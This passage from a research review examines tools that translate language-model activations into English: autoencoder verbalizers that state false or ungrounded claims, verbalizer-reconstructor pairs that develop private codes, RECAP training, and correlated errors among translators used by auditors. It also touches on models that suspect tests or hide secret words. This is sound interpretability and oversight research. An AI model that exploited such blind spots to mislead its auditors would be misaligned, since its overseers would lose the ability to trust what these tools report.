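| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 84.8% |
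| Apertus 8B | standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 73.6% |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 69.6% |

The explanations stayed about as useful and contained fewer false or unsupported claims, but such claims were still a clear majority of the total. Flow-NLA seems mainly to prevent training from making the explanations less accurate. Under standard training, the share of false or unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points after the warm start, while under Flow-NLA it stayed near or fell below its starting level.

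It isn't clear why the new reward has this effect. It rewards information beyond the mean, but it still rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, true or not. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this and say that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward. Denamganaï's proof also applies here, since a reconstructor that changes "copyright" back to "trademark" before removing the noise will get the same reward.

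Lek and colleagues also tested close alternatives, by pairing similar source texts that gave different answers to a question, just as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess. Late in standard training, the right explanation improved the judge's log-probability for the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 nats, enough to raise a probability of 50% to between 68% and 82%. Flow-NLA did about as well. This is more encouraging than the lineup results, but the alternatives were less closely matched because they came from separate texts, which usually differ in more than one claim.

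A more direct remedy is to reward accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing did this with a judge that compared explanations with the source text, and Zhao and colleagues rewarded text that preserved the source's meaning, details, names and numbers. Lek and colleagues avoided such rewards because they could bias explanations away from information that only the activation contains. A judge also can't use the source text to check a claim like "the hint changed the answer".

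Denamganaï suggests training autoencoders on lineups, rewarding explanations that help a reader reject similar alternatives. The true accounts of the model's processing would have to come from experiments like the one with hints, where a researcher can find out what caused an answer by rerunning the model without the hint.

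## Checking one translator against another

A reconstructor that trains with its verbalizer can learn to compensate for false wording, which is why Denamganaï's relabeled autoencoder keeps its score. A reader left out of that training has had no chance to learn this. Hiskias Dingeto used such a reader in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, after measuring how much a reconstruction depends on each claim in an explanation.

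### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto audited the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit's reconstruction score, *r*, depends on how closely the reconstruction points in the same direction as the real activation. A score of 0 is the average for unrelated activations, and 1 is a perfect match. A language model picked out the specific claims in each explanation and *flipped* them one at a time, for example by changing one place name to another. The drop in score is

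Δr = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with one claim flipped)

Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if the drop exceeds a threshold. The explanations scored 0.84 on average on web text, but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of its score, while hiding the content words left only 4%. So the reconstructor uses what an explanation is about, but hardly any single detail changes its output much.

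The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstructor responds weakly even to information that the activation contains. When Dingeto used the score to identify a topic that the activation definitely encoded, the result was correct only 28% of the time.

The figure can also easily come out too high. Dingeto tried two language models for the edits, and one of them changed the intended claim and nothing else only 68.4% of the time. Most of its other edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large. The published figures come from the other model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

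Many of the details may be missing from the activation. After correction for guessing, a linear probe recovered about 6% of specific facts from a single activation, compared with 18% for the general subject. The verbalizer states such details anyway. Dingeto also rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, but the share of grounded claims stayed the same.

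### Private codes in invented stories

A claim can be grounded without being true. To compare groundedness and truth exactly, Dingeto generated stories from a template in which a named person is at some place with some object, then does an activity and finds something, and trained a small language model on 120,000 of them. The activation came from a point after the first three details and before the last two, so it could not contain the last two. An autoencoder trained in the usual way still described all five.

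In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The autoencoder's explanation of the activation scored 0.94:

| Detail | True value | Claim in the explanation | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggling (not yet mentioned) | painting | 0.14 |
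| Thing found | bead (not yet mentioned) | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depends on the false place, object and activity, but hardly on the one true claim. "Painting" can't be information about Mia's activity, because the story hasn't reached that point. But if a verbalizer always names some activity, its choice can depend on something else in the activation, and the reconstructor can learn what each choice indicates.

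This is a private code. Dingeto found such codes in all five training runs, three of which used these stories and two a different set about customers in a marketplace. For the affected details, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80.

Dingeto then gave the explanations to an independent reconstructor trained without any of the pair's output. For the details with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. A reader who takes "market" literally learns nothing useful from it when Mia is in a forest, so changing it to another wrong place does little harm. True claims stayed grounded, which shows that the independent reconstructor wasn't just worse at reconstruction. A second independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different phrasing and a different order of details, gave nearly the same results.

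Like the outsider in the four-symbol example, the independent reconstructor must be taught what the words mean. This is easy with invented stories because their true descriptions are known. Nobody has true descriptions of a large language model's activations, so Denamganaï had to use Gemma's reconstructor on Qwen's explanations. On Gemma's explanations, Qwen's reconstructor did worse than Gemma's own in one of two comparisons. Both autoencoders were first trained on text written by a language model, so a reconstructor borrowed from one might not reveal a misuse of words that came from that text.

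Denamganaï also had an outside model reword explanations without changing their meaning. Half of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by at most about 2% of the distance to a different conversation's reconstruction. But 5% moved it by more than 25% of that distance, and a reader could not have told from the text which ones would. A released autoencoder may therefore use mostly ordinary English and still depend on its own conventions in a few cases.

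### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen content readable. (The judge that Bazzani and Mossing used to reward accurate claims changes only the verbalizer.) During training, small linear classifiers called *heads* read the activation and predict facts about the text, such as whether a particular word occurred recently. The training loss becomes

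L = L_text + w · L_heads

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is the heads' error, and *w* sets how much that error counts. The model is meant to lower the heads' error by storing the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. Because the model might adapt to its own heads, Dingeto measured success with new probes trained afterward.

Two simpler ideas had failed. Training the target model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions removed details that probes could previously read. Keeping a probe fixed while training the model further also failed, because the probe's accuracy fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there, but the model now stored it differently.

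RECAP worked almost perfectly on the invented stories. New probes recovered the chosen details every time, and the model's loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token. New autoencoders almost always described these details correctly and developed no private codes. For the Mia story, the explanation now mentioned the forest and the compass, and flipping either one lowered the score by about 0.33.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto trained it further to keep 64 common words readable. New probes then achieved an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 at detecting whether one of these words had occurred recently, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. Keeping 512 words readable raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

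A new verbalizer for this model was right 44% of the time when it named one of the chosen words, compared with 6% for a verbalizer on the ordinary model. A probe that found as many of the words was right about 80% of the time, so the verbalizer was failing to convey available information. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for true claims didn't close the gap. Grounded claims still outnumbered true ones, though by a smaller margin (0.33 instead of 0.42).

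An auditor could use the probe to check the verbalizer. In the invented stories, Dingeto flagged every claim that a confident probe contradicted. On the ordinary model, this check flagged 27 claims, all false, but missed 706 other false claims about details the activation could have held, mostly because the probe wasn't confident enough. On Pythia-160M, the probe's AUC for ranking the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones rose from 0.823 before RECAP to 0.965 after.

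Dingeto then replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, choosing the false words that kept the reconstruction score highest. The probe still distinguished true from false with an AUC of 0.952 on the RECAP model, but performed at chance on the ordinary model. For words outside the chosen 64, RECAP gave no advantage.

RECAP's main limitation is that its heads, like probes, need a correct label for every fact they learn to predict, so the method can't be applied to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Most of RECAP's effect also disappeared within 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, though using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of it. When Dingeto replaced the readable content with content from elsewhere, the model's behavior barely changed.

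### What agreement proves

Auditors will usually have to compare translators of models that were not trained with RECAP. Suppose two translators each choose among ten possible readings of an activation, only one of which is right, and each chooses correctly 70% of the time.

If two translators are each right on 70% of activations and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of activations and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. With nine wrong readings to choose from, they pick the same one in a ninth of those cases, or 1% of all activations. They therefore agree on 50% of activations, and an agreed reading is right 0.49 / 0.50 = 98% of the time.

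Now suppose both translators fail on exactly the same activations, and when they fail they choose the same wrong reading 60% of the time. Both are right on 70% of activations, and they agree on a wrong reading for 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. An agreed reading is now right only 0.70 / 0.88 = 80% of the time. The table separates the two kinds of dependence:

| Activations on which they fail | Same wrong reading when both fail | How often they agree | Agreed readings that are right |
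|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 1 in 9 | 50% | 98% |
| independent | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| the same | 1 in 9 | 73% | 95% |
| the same | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| the same | always | 100% | 70% |

In the last row, the second translator adds nothing. An auditor without ground truth can observe how often the translators agree, but not how often they are right. An agreement rate of 88% could come from the fourth row, or from two independent translators that are each right about 94% of the time. In the second case, more than 99.9% of the readings they agreed on would be right.

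*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

In a second collection, with 349 models, most questions had nine wrong answers, as in the example above. The models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected from random choice. If the fourth row used 42.3%, an agreed reading would be right 85% of the time.

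In the second collection, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. Even after accounting for these factors, more accurate models had more errors in common. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing translators from different companies may therefore help less than expected.

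The same problem affects language models that grade other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones. Many of the scores for translators also come from language model judges. Exam questions are quite different from activations, though, so translators could share errors at a higher or lower rate.

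### Where shared errors come from

Translators of activations have several things in common that could make them wrong in the same way, including the warm-start text. Two verbalizers that learned from Zhang and Turner's false guesses might well agree about the Portuguese fishing villages, but their agreement would only show that they learned from the same text.

The translators often share a base model too, since most start as copies of the target model. Translators with the same background knowledge will tend to fill gaps with the same guesses, such as the countries that verbalizers seemed to infer from people's names in the PersonaQA tests. They can also agree because they share a blind spot. If a model has an odd habit, several oracles built on it might all fail to mention the habit, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence that it isn't there.

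Some words are also likely guesses for any model trained on English. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on fine-tuned models that each had a different target word. An autoencoder described how each model's activations differed from the original model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other target words. Each description consisted of four samples, and a mention in any of them counted. Someone who tested only the "book" model would have overestimated the method, and a second translator with the same tendency would have seemed to confirm the first one's answer.

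An oracle's answers can also be checked against each other by repeating the same question. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked oracles for a model's secret word twenty times and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. For a model hiding the word "blue", this measure gave 75% confidence to a correct answer and 10% to a wrong one, although the oracle had reported 100% confidence in both. Across four oracles, it was the best-calibrated measure for free-text answers, meaning that its confidence came closest to the share of answers that were right.

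Agreement between answers can therefore be informative even when they all come from a single oracle. But Torrielli and colleagues needed five words with known answers to tune how much the oracle's responses varied, and they could check this calibration only because they knew all the secret words. The calibration might not carry over to questions about what a model suspects.

Scoring twenty candidate words directly, instead of letting the oracle write freely, raised its accuracy and in some cases more than doubled it. The paper's explanation is that generic answers such as "secret" compete with the right word in free text. An auditor can use this method only if she can list the possible answers in advance.

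Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the methods have less in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, supported one of their explanations with internal features found by another method. Such features don't depend on an autoencoder's warm-start text, though their labels usually come from language models too.

### Disagreement without error

Two translations can also differ without either being wrong, as the input and output descriptions of some features did. Denamganaï had a language model split an activation oracle's answers and an autoencoder's explanations for the same Gemma activations into short concepts and compare them. It found no support in the explanations for 71% of the oracle's concepts, and none in the oracle's answers for 84% of the autoencoder's. In the examples Denamganaï looked at first, the oracle described the conversation, while the autoencoder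 described the format and plan of the coming reply. Low overlap like this is weak evidence against either translator unless they contradict each other about the same thing.

Sparse autoencoders learn partly different features even when they differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two of them on Pythia-160M activations from the same texts in the same order. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest match in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions were similar enough. Only 42% of the roughly 33,000 features were shared. For larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

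An auditor who kept only the shared features would discard some good ones. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder was unrelated, with a description that scored 0.56. On average, though, shared features had better descriptions. An older way of training sparse autoencoders gave more stable dictionaries, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on the method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

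Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features, which recur across runs, carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the model's output. Unstable features, which vary between runs, mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But a group of unstable features may still reflect something that appears in every run.

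Suppose a model uses a plane within its activation space. One autoencoder might describe the plane with directions pointing north and east, and another with directions pointing northeast and southeast. None of the first autoencoder's directions match the second's, but both pairs describe the same plane. Comparing the planes would show agreement that comparing individual directions would miss.

The disagreements are harder to reconcile when two explanations describe different algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied tiny networks that compute simple logical functions. One function, XOR, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods give the same answer for every input but use different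 intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues searched a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each for parts that could compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. They then looked for ways to assign a logical operation to each neuron in these parts, and found an average of 535.8 per part that fitted the neurons' activations. This came to more than 45,000 explanations, without counting those that differed only in which activation values stood for true and false.

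They also started from two written algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways. Someone who had tested only one could easily have concluded that it was the network's algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match under the second method. But networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model has to do far more, which might rule out many explanations, but it also has far more neurons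 in which to find them. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem is as severe at that scale.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" suggests that having several explanations of a network may be acceptable if each one lets people predict and control it. This is reasonable for a small network that computes XOR. An auditor may need more, because two translations that fit every test so far can predict different behavior in a new situation. For example, one translator might say a model refused because it suspected a test, and another might say it refused because of the user's request. The auditor could remove the signs of a test, keep the request the same and see whether the model still refuses.
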